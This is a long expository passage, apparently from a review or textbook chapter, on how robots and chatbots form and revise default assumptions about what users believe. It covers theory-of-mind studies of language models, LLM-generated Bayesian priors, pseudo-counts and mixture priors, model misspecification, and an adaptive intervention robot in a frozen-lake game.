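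The researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people in August 2025 and found a similar effect, although ratings of cognitive capacities had fallen somewhat overall. A default assumption from 2024 would therefore have been slightly out of date by then.

Seeing more of a mind in a chatbot didn't make people trust its facts more. In the first experiment, people who watched the companion video trusted language models' outputs less than people who watched the tool video. In the second, all four groups agreed with an assistant's answers to factual questions about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time. The machine video made a difference only when an answer contradicted itself. People who saw that video agreed with 57% of these answers, compared with 62% across all groups. A chatbot would be wrong to assume that someone who talks to it like a friend also expects it to be right.

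### What twenty students believed about Copilot

Averages like these don't show how people think a chatbot works. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people from a London university use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. All had used other chatbots or voice assistants, but none had used Copilot. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, so its mistakes may not be typical of current assistants.

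Most participants thought of the chatbot as a search engine that summarised its results, which was close to the truth. They also agreed that it chose information by popularity, but meant different things by this. Some thought it used the top search results, some the most visited pages, and others whatever its sources repeated most often. One believed it learned from how earlier users had judged its answers.

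Participants also wrote requests in conflicting ways. Some gave as much detail as possible because they expected a more detailed answer, while others kept requests short because they thought Copilot would miss things in long ones. When it failed, participants often blamed their own wording. This complicates the rule for generalizing, because a user who thinks she asked badly may not lower her estimate of the chatbot. She may also keep rewording a request that it can't fulfil.

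Citations reassured participants even when they hadn't opened the sources. One participant who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme judged a source reliable because it came from a health service trust. The interviewer asked what the page was about, and it turned out to describe a method, with "thyme" in its name, for talking to people in distress. The participant still thought the answer was probably correct because it sounded logical. Participants knew that chatbots make things up and said they would check anything important, but many would have used a search engine, the same kind of source they thought Copilot was using.

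The users had learned what they knew about Copilot from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned using the developer's advice on writing requests. No one asked Copilot how it produced its answers, so an assistant that explained itself only when asked would not have corrected any of these beliefs.

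## Language models as stand-ins for an unknown user

Researchers watched and interviewed those twenty students to learn what they believed about Copilot. A robot about to act in front of a stranger has no such interviews and may have no labels from earlier observers, but it can describe its plan to a language model and ask how a person watching would see it. Its default assumption about the stranger's view then comes from text about people in general, which need not mention this robot or this person.

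### Asking GPT-4 what an observer would think

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested the idea on GPT-4 in September 2023. They wrote 20 situations, one for each combination of five settings and four kinds of behaviour. The settings included the Fetch robot, a rescue team and a cargo port. The behaviour was explicable, legible (it reveals the robot's goal), predictable (it reveals the remaining steps) or obfuscatory (it hides the goal). In one situation, Fetch must take a block to a place on its left or one on its right. It picks up the block and steps left, and the model must say whether an observer would find this legible.

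A hundred people, 20 in each setting, answered the same yes-or-no questions as GPT-4. On these plain questions, the researchers found no statistical difference between the model's answers and people's. Their test compared only the overall distributions of answers, so it couldn't show that the model and the participants agreed about each plan.

The researchers also scored everyone against their own answer key. Participants matched it in 75% to 83% of cases for legible, predictable and obfuscatory behaviour, but in only 44% for explicability, where only six of 20 matched it on the Fetch plan. Explicability depends on what observers expect, so if most of them disagree with the key, a robot should use a stand-in that gives the observers' answer. GPT-4 judged the Fetch plan inexplicable, and participants' agreement with its explanation averaged only 2.4 out of 5.

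Verma and colleagues then added a statement to each situation that the human observer couldn't see the robot, and offered "Can't say" as a third answer. This was the right answer in all 20 cases, but GPT-4 gave it in only one. GPT-4 also did worse when the researchers added irrelevant details, such as an uninformative label on the robot.

For comparison, 20 more people watched videos of a real Fetch picking up the block and stepping left. When the researchers blurred the robot, 75% of viewers chose "Can't say" and 25% chose "No". "No" is also defensible, because viewers can't infer a goal from a plan they can't see. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images reported that it couldn't see the robot in the blurred frames but still got the question wrong.

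The gap between 75% and one in 20 somewhat overstates the difference between the viewers and GPT-4, because the viewers faced one situation and experienced the blur themselves, while GPT-4 had to apply a written sentence to 20 situations. Its mistake would still matter in a home, where a robot relying on GPT-4 could conclude that Owen had understood a manoeuvre it carried out while he was in another room.

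### What has changed since 2023

Newer models do much better on the standard tests of reasoning about beliefs. In the best-known test, Sally puts an object somewhere and leaves, Anne moves it, and the question is where Sally will look. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini on such stories, and only Grok made an error. The models also handled most stories that the researchers had altered to make the familiar answer wrong, and Claude did better on these with its reasoning switched on.

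The models still had trouble working out what a character can see. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is at school. The flower is in plain view when Adu returns, so he should go to the suitcase. Claude predicted that he would look on the chest, describing the story in its reasoning as a classic false belief task. Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok failed all four stories of this kind, and GPT-5 got half marks on two. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found a similar weakness in GPT-4, which was right only about 20% of the time about what someone would think was in a transparent container with a misleading label.

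Conversations in which people come and go are closer to life in a household. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a rerun of FANToM, a 2023 test of who knows what in a group, on 174 of its 870 sets of questions. The strictest score counts a set only if the model gets every question about people's beliefs right. On this score, GPT-4 got 12.3 in 2023 and GPT-5.5 got 67.4 in the rerun, compared with 87.5 for people. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a latecomer knew a story told before he arrived. A household robot that made this mistake would be assuming shared knowledge, which its designer had added the language model to avoid. Some of the test's answers are doubtful, and these may account for part of the remaining gap.

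A robot that runs a smaller model on its own hardware may not get these benefits. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Michaelov and Rivière (2026) tested 41 models with downloadable weights and found that only 34% were sensitive to what a character knew. Larger models were more sensitive.

### A correct answer may be a poor prediction

People don't reason about beliefs perfectly, so a model that does can still be a bad stand-in for them. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Nutchanon Yongsatianchot, in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) repeats the 2007 false-belief experiment that found a curse of knowledge in adults. Alice puts her violin in the blue one of four containers and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container and rearranges all four. The task is to predict where Alice will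 look first.

GPT-5 gave the blue container a probability of about 100%, which is the ideal answer. People in the original experiment gave it 59% to 71%, depending on what they knew about the violin's new location. When Yongsatianchot prompted GPT-5 to predict the average person's answer, it gave 80% to 85%, which was below the ideal but still too high. Between 46% and 62% of its reasoning traces included references to published research, such as studies in which 80% to 90% of people choose the original container. Those studies typically used two containers rather than four. A language model standing in for a robot's user could make the same kind of mistake by applying findings about one machine to another that people see differently.

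The direction of the error also depends on the model. On the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), GPT-5 scored about 25 percentage points above people, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 and 21 points below them. A designer who switched models could therefore change the robot's default assumption without meaning to.

Models may be particularly bad at predicting what confuses people. According to The Decoder's *The "curse of knowledge" means smarter AI models don't understand*, researchers asked more than 20 models, including GPT-5, to estimate how difficult exam questions would be for human students, and the models did poorly. A language model that has read Fetch's manual might likewise fail to recognize that the tuck needs explaining.

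### Helping a user who is mistaken

A model can also infer what a person believes and then fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap in how models predict and judge people's behaviour, and *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in the help that models give. In one *BASIS* example, a programmer gets an error saying that a Python module is missing and asks an agent to reinstall it. The module is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so following the request would leave the error in place.

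BASIS has 390 such cases in software, education, culture and personal preferences. In each, the user's request rests on a false belief about the task. The researchers first asked each model simply to help. They then gave it the same information and told it to infer the user's beliefs and background and use them in its solution. In a third version, the model also saw up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The table gives solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four subjects.

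| Model | Asked to help | Told to infer beliefs first | Same instruction, with ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

The instruction helped every model on average, although Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on preferences. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 26.0 when told to think step by step, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. Conversation helped much more than the instruction. But the extra turns also contained clues to the underlying problem, so the scores don't show how much of that gain came from understanding the user better.

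Ruan and colleagues also gave models a description of the user's beliefs and background. A correct description generally improved the solutions. One taken from a different case made them worse on average for every model tested, so a default based on the wrong person can do more harm than no default.

The scores have some weaknesses. A language model invented the users' beliefs and requests, and Qwen3.8-27B, one of the six models tested, graded the solutions, though it agreed with human experts on 83% of a sample. Every user in BASIS is also mistaken, so looking for a mistake can raise a model's score, and imagining one never lowers it. An agent that followed the same instruction with real users might start correcting people who were right. Still, about 47% of instructions in a set of real coding conversations that the researchers analysed were incomplete or wrong, and agents recognised this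 and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases.

BASIS concerns beliefs about the task, though. The programmer who is wrong about Python may have an accurate view of the agent.

### A prior written by a language model

A yes-or-no answer from a language model gives a robot little to revise later. In October 2026, Arcanjo and colleagues published Agentic-Priors, a method that turns a language model's guesses about a new user's preferences, such as how much a traveller would pay for a faster journey, into a probability distribution.

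The method starts with a description of the choice and, if available, a short profile, such as a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The language model then outputs her preferences in units that people write about. For a choice between an ordinary train, a car and Swissmetro, a proposed high-speed line, it outputs three amounts in Swiss francs: how much she would pay to save an hour, how much more she would pay for the train than for Swissmetro if time and cost were equal, and how much more she would pay for the car than for Swissmetro under the same condition.

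A formula converts each amount into a coefficient, which says how strongly that feature affects her choices. For travel time it is

β_time = −c × v / 60,

where v is the value of an hour in francs and c is the weight of one franc. If v is 30, each extra minute counts against a journey as much as half a franc. After putting the coefficients on a common scale, the method places a normal distribution around each one, with the same width for all. This is the prior.

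Each journey's appeal, u, is the sum of its features multiplied by their coefficients. The probability that she chooses journey j is

exp(u_j) / Σ exp(u_k),

where the sum covers all the journeys on offer. Bayes' rule then revises the coefficients after her choices:

P(β | choices) ∝ P(β) × Π P(choice | β).

Suppose she can save 20 minutes by paying 15 francs more. At 30 francs an hour, the saving is worth 10 francs to her, so the prior predicts she will probably refuse. If she pays, the method raises its estimate of what her time is worth.

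Arcanjo and colleagues tested the method on seven sets of real survey answers and travel records, with 100 test users in each. The table shows how often each prior correctly predicted a user's choice before the method had any data on that user's choices. The uninformed prior centres every coefficient on zero. The last column shows results for a prior fitted to hundreds of other people's choices and adjusted for the user's profile.

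| Choice | Uninformed | Language model, no profile | Language model, with profile | Fitted to other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 70.3% |
| London travel | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 50.1% |
| Petrol or electric car | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 66.0% |
| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 54.0% |
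| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 74.5% |

With a profile, the language model's prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than the uninformed one. The largest gains somewhat overstate the benefit, because the uninformed prior did worse than guessing on both sets of travel choices. The advantage also faded quickly, and for London travel, electric cars and beer, a single observed choice closed the accuracy gap.

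The researchers also calculated how many people a designer would have to survey to get an equally good prior. Measured by a score that rewards well-judged probabilities, the number was between about six and 40, depending on the choice. Measured by accuracy, it was at most about six, except for beer, where it was about 65. So the method is most useful for a product's first few users.

### From preferences to views of a robot

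To use this method for M_h^R, a designer would need the language model to estimate what a newcomer expects of the robot. These expectations are easy to express as numbers. For example, the model could estimate how likely the newcomer thinks the robot is to succeed in carrying a box upstairs, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how much one dropped box would lower that figure.

The language model's predictions would also have to reflect what people think of robots like this one. Its training text contains a great deal about what train passengers will pay to save an hour, but much less about what people expect from a household robot that went on sale last month. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, found that GPT-4's answers correlated strongly with people's about how a robot should communicate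 (0.82) and how desirable, intentional or surprising a behaviour was (0.83). But no model they tested correlated strongly with people on whether robots and humans are judged differently. A stand-in with this weakness might predict that people see a robot much as they would see a human helper.

The person's choices would also have to reveal her view of the robot. A traveller who pays for the faster train shows that she values time, but Owen may carry his own box because he expects the robot to crash or because he likes the exercise. The robot could use a language model to judge how well each explanation fits. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) does something similar for goals. Its language model predicts what a person would do under each possible goal, and its robot compares these predictions with what the person did. To infer a person's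 view of it, the robot would need a list of possible views in place of the possible goals.

Arcanjo and colleagues assume that a person's coefficients stay the same from one choice to the next. This is reasonable for a few questions about trains, but Dana's view of the robot changes whenever she watches it work. If she stops asking for help after it drops a box, the robot shouldn't infer that she had always doubted it, so it would need a rule for how people learn from what they see, like the ones fitted to the drone operators.

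### Whose expectations are they?

A prior from a language model reflects the people who wrote its training text and the companies that trained it, in proportions that a robot's designer can't inspect. Adding a profile of the user doesn't necessarily fit the prior to that user. In four of the seven sets of choices above, the prior was slightly more accurate without a profile, and Arcanjo and colleagues conclude that most of the prior's value comes from knowledge of the task. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites earlier work showing that simulations based on such descriptions of people are fragile.

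Language models can also simulate people whose average answers resemble those of real people but whose variation and subgroup patterns do not, according to studies cited in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026). A default based on such an average could fit neither Dana nor Owen, as could one from a system that pools its labellers' judgements. Asking the model to simulate several different newcomers would be better than asking for a typical one, but the designer would still need data from real people to find out how common each type is.

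### How confident should the prior be?

A language model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. On questions in *CogBattery* (2026) that compare the two, models were right 65.9% of the time on average but reported 85.9% confidence, while people were right 72.2% of the time and reported 79.3%. Arcanjo and colleagues asked their model for a plausible range around each preference, and had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the prior updated on choices as quickly as one with a fixed width. Asking the model eight times and using the spread of its answers didn't work either, because that spread reflects randomness in how the model writes, not uncertainty about the user. They chose a single width using data from 100 Swiss travellers and kept it for everything else.

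Such overconfidence could make the robot almost disregard Owen's own answer. Suppose a language model predicts that newcomers give the robot a 75% chance of carrying a box safely, with a standard deviation of 2 points. The robot asks Owen, who says 10%, and it treats such answers as having a standard deviation of 15 points. If it weights the prediction and the answer by their precision, it will still estimate his expectation at about 74%. If the prediction's standard deviation were 16 times as large, at 32 points, the same answer would bring the estimate down to about 22%.

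The factor of 16 comes from one model's guesses about Swiss travellers, so a robot's designer would have to find the right width by asking some real newcomers what they expect. Those answers could soon replace the language model's guess. In Arcanjo and colleagues' data, once a survey had reached 25 people, its average was at least as good a starting point as the language model's on all seven sets of choices.

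## When a default misleads and how fast to give it up

A survey of 25 newcomers gives a robot's designer an average to start from. It also shows how much the newcomers differ, which determines how quickly the robot should stop relying on the average once it has evidence about a particular person.

### How much weight one person's evidence deserves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a household robot estimates what share of its limits each user knows. Among earlier users, the share averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation between people, t, of 0.1. Each conversation about a chore gives the robot a rough reading of that user's share. A user's readings vary around the true share with a standard deviation, s, of 0.2.

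Bayes' rule weights the default and the readings by their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precision of the default is 1/t², and the precision of the average of n readings is n/s². The weight on the person's own average is therefore

(n/s²) / (n/s² + 1/t²) = n / (n + s²/t²),

and the rest stays on the default. The ratio s²/t² is the default's pseudo-count. Here it is 0.04/0.01, so the default counts for as much as four readings. Noisier readings would raise the pseudo-count, and larger differences between people would lower it.

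Dana, who thinks the robot can lift anything, knows only 10% of its limits, and her readings average 0.1 from the start. After four readings, the robot gives them a weight of 4/8 and gives the rest to its default of 0.7, so its estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40. After 16 readings, their weight is 16/20 and the estimate is 0.22. The robot needs 44 readings to get within 0.05 of the true value.

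The same default helps most people. After four readings, the weighted estimate has a smaller expected squared error than the person's own average if their true share is within about 0.17 of the population mean. That covers about 92% of people if true shares follow a bell curve. Across that population, the default halves the expected squared error, but for Dana it makes that error about nine times as large.

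The textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* reports a simulation with the same pattern. Nine of its ten true values lay between −0.81 and 1.89, and the tenth was 4. Pulling all ten estimates towards zero reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 and improved each of the nine ordinary estimates, but the error for the tenth rose from 1.08 to 2.04.

The chapter also describes a compromise that limits how far the default can pull an estimate away from the person's own average. Its example is the baseball player Clemente, who had hits in 40% of his first 45 attempts in 1970. Weighting his record with those of 17 other players gave a prediction of 29.4% for the rest of the season. Limiting the pull to one standard error raised the prediction to 33.4%, closer to the 34.6% he achieved. Across all 18 players, the limit loses only about 10% of the benefit of using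 the group. For Dana, the same limit would change the estimate after four readings from 0.40 to 0.20.

The designer also has to estimate t, and errors in it have a large effect because the formula squares it. If a few early users happened to agree and the designer set t at 0.05, the pseudo-count would be 16, and Dana's estimate would still be 0.58 after four readings. Arcanjo and colleagues saw this kind of overconfidence when they fitted priors to fewer than about six Chinese car buyers. The pattern of variation matters as well as its size. When they kept the language model's guesses but replaced the fixed width around them with the variation in real population data, the method learned faster on six of their seven sets of choices.

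### Allowing for a second group

When t is 0.1, Dana is six standard deviations below the mean. The bell curve implies that about one person in a billion knows as little as she does, so the robot treats her readings mostly as noise. Real populations may be less uniform. For example, about a tenth of Guo and Yang's drone operators were disbelievers.

Suppose, then, that 90% of users belong to a typical group centred on 0.7 and 10% to a second group centred on 0.1, each with the same spread of 0.1. The robot gets one reading of 0.1. Readings from either group vary around its centre with a variance of t² + s², or 0.05, so a typical user is only exp(−0.6²/0.10), or 0.027, times as likely to produce this reading as someone from the second group. The probability that the user belongs to the second group is then

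0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027) = 0.80.

If she does, the best estimate is 0.10. If she is a typical user, the weighting formula gives 0.58. The robot takes a weighted average of the two, 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.58, which is just under 0.20. The table compares this default with two others when every reading is 0.1.

| Default | No readings | 1 reading | 4 readings | 16 readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical group alone | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
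| One bell curve fitted to everyone | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Two groups | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The robot learns about Dana faster with a single curve fitted to everyone than with one fitted only to the typical group, because including the minority makes the curve wider. But the robot also reacts more to noise in a typical user's readings, giving the first one a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.20. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models with Factorization for Content-Based Recommendation* (2014) proposes a more flexible prior for recommender systems out of a similar concern, that a prior shared by all users can distort the profiles of those with totally different interests.

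Reacting quickly makes the robot misjudge typical users who give one odd response. Suppose someone who knows 70% of the limits produces a reading of 0.1 because her young son made the request. The robot's estimate drops to about 0.20, but it would have been 0.58 if the robot had assumed that every user belonged to the typical group. Only about 1.5% of typical users would give a first reading low enough to make the second group more likely than not. But there are so many typical users that they would make up about one in six of the people the robot placed in that group.

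A second reading of 0.7 would bring the probability of the second group back to 10% and raise the estimate to 0.56. The robot can't make this correction if it treats its first classification as final. The user would then be in the same position as the expert who gets novice answers and never has a chance to show what they know.

In *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender system to test the effect of classifying new users permanently. Users with the same background fell into two hidden types with opposite preferences, 65% in one and 35% in the other. When the system permanently assigned everyone to the more likely type, its choices succeeded 50.6% of the time for the minority. When it instead revised the probability of each type after each session, its success rate for the minority was 65.3%. A system with no information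 from earlier users had a success rate of 63.8% for these users, so permanently assigning them to the wrong type was worse than having no default.

The best pseudo-count depended on how closely new users resembled old ones. Raising it from 1 to 40 nearly tripled the system's early advantage over starting from nothing when they matched, but halved that advantage when they didn't. Lebedeva and colleagues also ran a 25-day quiz for 713 registered participants, but they compared the full system only with random questions, and its benefit was clear only in a subset of 52 people. The simulations are therefore better evidence about priors, although they concern people's preferences rather than their views of an agent.

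A designer can include a second group only after noticing it. If a tenth of users belong to it, a pilot with ten people has a 35% chance of including none of them, and a pilot with 38 has a 2% chance. Reserving a small probability for an unseen group protects against this with little downside. If the designer had given Dana's group only 1%, four readings of 0.1 would still have raised its probability to about 99%.

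### When more evidence doesn't help

Every default in the table eventually leads the robot to the right answer about Dana. But in four situations, the robot could observe someone indefinitely and still be wrong.

**The default gives the true view zero probability.** Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each view by how likely the evidence is under that view, so a view that starts at zero stays there. Suppose a robot allows for only two kinds of user, one who accepts nine in ten of its offers of help and one who accepts half. Owen accepts one in ten. After ten offers and nine refusals, the robot is practically certain that he is the second kind, and further refusals make it more certain. It therefore keeps expecting him to accept the next offer half the time.

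The remedy is to check whether even the best candidate explains what the person does. Someone who accepts half of all offers would refuse nine or more out of ten only about 1% of the time, so the robot has good reason to doubt its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, built such a check into a robot arm that learns what people want. In one case, a person pushes the arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of things people might care about doesn't include distance from the table. The robot assumes that

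P(push | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the push under θ),

where θ is a possible objective and β measures how well the person's behaviour fits it. Other methods fix β in advance, but this robot estimates it together with θ. Suppose that pushing costs one unit under every objective on the list, that not pushing costs nothing, and that β is equally likely to be 5 or 0. With β at 5, the chance of a push is 0.7%; with β at 0, where behaviour is random, it is 50%. One push therefore raises the probability that β is 0 to about 99%. The robot then learns little from the push, instead of forcing it to fit an objective that the person doesn't have.

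The check needs a lot of data because some candidate on a long list can usually explain any one push. Bobu and colleagues expect the robot to need many varied examples before it becomes clear that no candidate explains them all. A low β also doesn't show what is missing from the list, so somebody still has to identify it and add it.

**The robot's rule for how people learn is wrong.** Suppose a robot correctly believes that Owen gives it a 20% chance of success on a chore, as if he had seen one success and four failures. It then completes 20 chores without a mistake, adds 20 successes to his tally and estimates that he now expects success 84% of the time (21/25). But Owen thinks a technician is steering the robot, so he credits the technician and stays at 20%, and each further success moves the robot's estimate further from his.

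Research on inferring what people want from how they act suggests how accurate a model of people has to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that it is possible to construct small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred goals. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, those errors grow at most in proportion to the error in the model. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that inferences about simulated short-sighted people were very poor when the model assumed a standard, noisily rational person, and much better when it assumed short-sightedness, even of the wrong degree or type. So a designer needs the right kind of rule for how people learn about a robot, but may not need the exact rule.

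A robot can consider several rules at once, including one in which successes don't count, and keep those that predict what the person says or does next. To do this, it needs the person's answers as well as a record of its own results. In Biswas and colleagues' simulations, ten ratings were often too few to identify a rule. Skipping this check can also waste effort. In an example from Losey and Sadigh, a robot pushes a table away from the goal to communicate an objective. If the person learns nothing from the push, the robot has only made the job longer.

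**Two views predict the same behaviour.** Owen may carry his own boxes because he thinks the robot will drop them or take them to the wrong room. If he is equally likely to carry a box under either belief, watching him carry a hundred boxes won't help the robot tell which of the two he holds.

The robot needs a probe that Owen would respond to differently depending on which view he holds. It could offer to carry a cushion, which won't break if it falls. Suppose Owen would accept with a probability of 0.8 if he is worried about drops and 0.2 if he is worried about the wrong room. If the robot started with even odds and he accepts, the probability that he is worried about drops rises from 50% to 80%. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) applies this idea to people's goals. Its robots plan actions that steer a person into situations where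 the person's next move reveals more. The probe takes time, and the cushion may not have needed moving. The probe can also change the view it measures, because Owen sees whether the cushion arrives safely.

**The person's view has changed.** The weighting formula treats all readings as evidence about one fixed number, so it counts old readings as much as new ones. Suppose a user's first 16 readings are all 0.7. A neighbour then convinces her that the robot has no limits, and the next four readings are 0.1. The formula still gives an estimate of 0.60.

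If the robot instead moved its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new reading, it would reach 0.35 after those four. But even for a steady user, readings this noisy would keep the estimate varying with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and a single odd reading would have as much influence after a year as in the first month.

People may also change how they react to a robot, not just what they currently expect of it. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) models these separately, with a fast process for a person's immediate response and a slow one for the rules behind it. For example, a driver who used to yield to an autonomous car may gradually become more aggressive. A robot that discarded old readings but kept the old rules would then misinterpret new readings. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) addresses a similar problem caused by goals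 that change within a single task.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

The weighted estimate minimises the average squared error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. In the household example, their consequences are very different. If the robot overestimates what Dana knows, it doesn't warn her, and a chest may fall on her. If it underestimates what a typical user knows, that user has to listen to a list of limits they have already learned.

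Suppose the list takes two minutes, and skipping it with someone like Dana does as much harm, on average, as losing 100 minutes. The robot should then go through the list whenever the probability that the user is like Dana exceeds 2/100, or 2%. Since a tenth of newcomers are like her, it should start by giving everyone the list, even though nine in ten don't need it.

But it can stop quickly. One reading of 0.7 lowers the probability to 0.3%, and any first reading above about 0.54 lowers it below 2%. About three-quarters of typical users would give a reading that high, compared with about one in 40 of the Danas. If the penalty were higher, the robot would need stronger evidence before staying silent, as in the ask-or-tell calculation for the rescue commander.

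*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) suggests a different way to be careful, by building the less harmful error into the model. It studies robots that are wrong about which options a person could choose from. If a shopper had no way to judge a cheaper package on its merits, a robot that doesn't know this may conclude that she likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot learns the opposite of her preference. Other errors of this kind do much less harm, so designers may be able to choose models that make those errors instead.

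Deliberate bias is useful when a designer can't put probabilities on people's views. When the robot has those probabilities, it is better to keep the estimate accurate and be cautious in the decision. Otherwise, an estimate set low for warnings about heavy loads will also affect decisions where guessing too low does more harm than guessing too high. For example, reciting every limit to Owen could strengthen his belief that the robot is useless.

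### A robot that starts with a wide belief

A designer who doesn't trust any population prior can give the robot a default that is easy to overturn. Natarajan and colleagues did this for their frozen-lake robot, which can block or override a player's moves. The robot starts by assuming that the player's probability of complying with its interventions is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

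This belief is equivalent to one imagined acceptance and one imagined refusal, a pseudo-count of two. If the player refuses the first four interventions, the robot's estimate of how often she will comply falls from 50% to about 17%. A robot that started with 80 imagined acceptances and 20 imagined refusals would still expect her to comply about 77% of the time after the same four refusals.

The lake was a grid of 64 squares, some of them slippery. The player and the robot could each check only the four neighbouring squares. The player judged 90% of squares correctly in clear areas but only 40% in fog, while the robot was right 75% of the time everywhere. The team started each round with 80 points and gained 30 for reaching the goal. It lost one point per step, two for each use of a perfectly accurate sensor, and ten for each fall, which also sent it back to the start. Here too, a missed warning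 could do much more harm than a needless one.

After the player chose each move, the robot simulated 100 ways the game might continue, using its current belief about the player's compliance, and then decided whether to intervene and whether to explain why. In simulated games, this robot averaged about 80 points, compared with about 18 for a planner that ran the same number of simulations without a model of the player.

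The researchers first had 30 people play ten rounds with robots that followed a fixed rule for when to intervene, and analysed the results for 29 of them. Teams scored more when the robot intervened than when it didn't. They scored most when it took control, but most players liked that style least and preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why. Explanations didn't improve scores. No style was best for both scores and preferences, which is a reason for the robot to adapt its interventions to the player.

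Another 28 people then tried the adaptive robot. Each played two rounds with it, two with fixed-rule robots, and two with an adaptive robot designed to make the team fail. The researchers excluded two people for graphics problems and one who completed none of the six rounds successfully, leaving 25 in the analysis. Teams scored significantly more with the helpful adaptive robot than with either alternative (p < 0.001), and players trusted it more. It was the favourite of 68% of players, while 20% preferred a fixed-rule robot.

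These results support adapting to each player, but they don't show that a wide starting belief is better than a prior based on earlier players, because the researchers didn't test a robot with such a prior. Data from the 29 people in the first study could have supplied one. *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) used priors based on earlier participants for a task in which a person and a robot turned a table together. It estimated how readily each earlier participant complied with the robot's verbal commands and adapted to its actions, then used the two distributions as priors for new users. People were generally more likely to follow a command than to give way when the robot only pushed in another direction.

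A robot with a wide belief would have to relearn that difference with each new person. This might matter little on the lake, because the robot could intervene many times in a round and its pseudo-count was only two. A robot that gets one chance to stop someone before an accident would gain more from knowing what earlier users did, if the new user resembles them.
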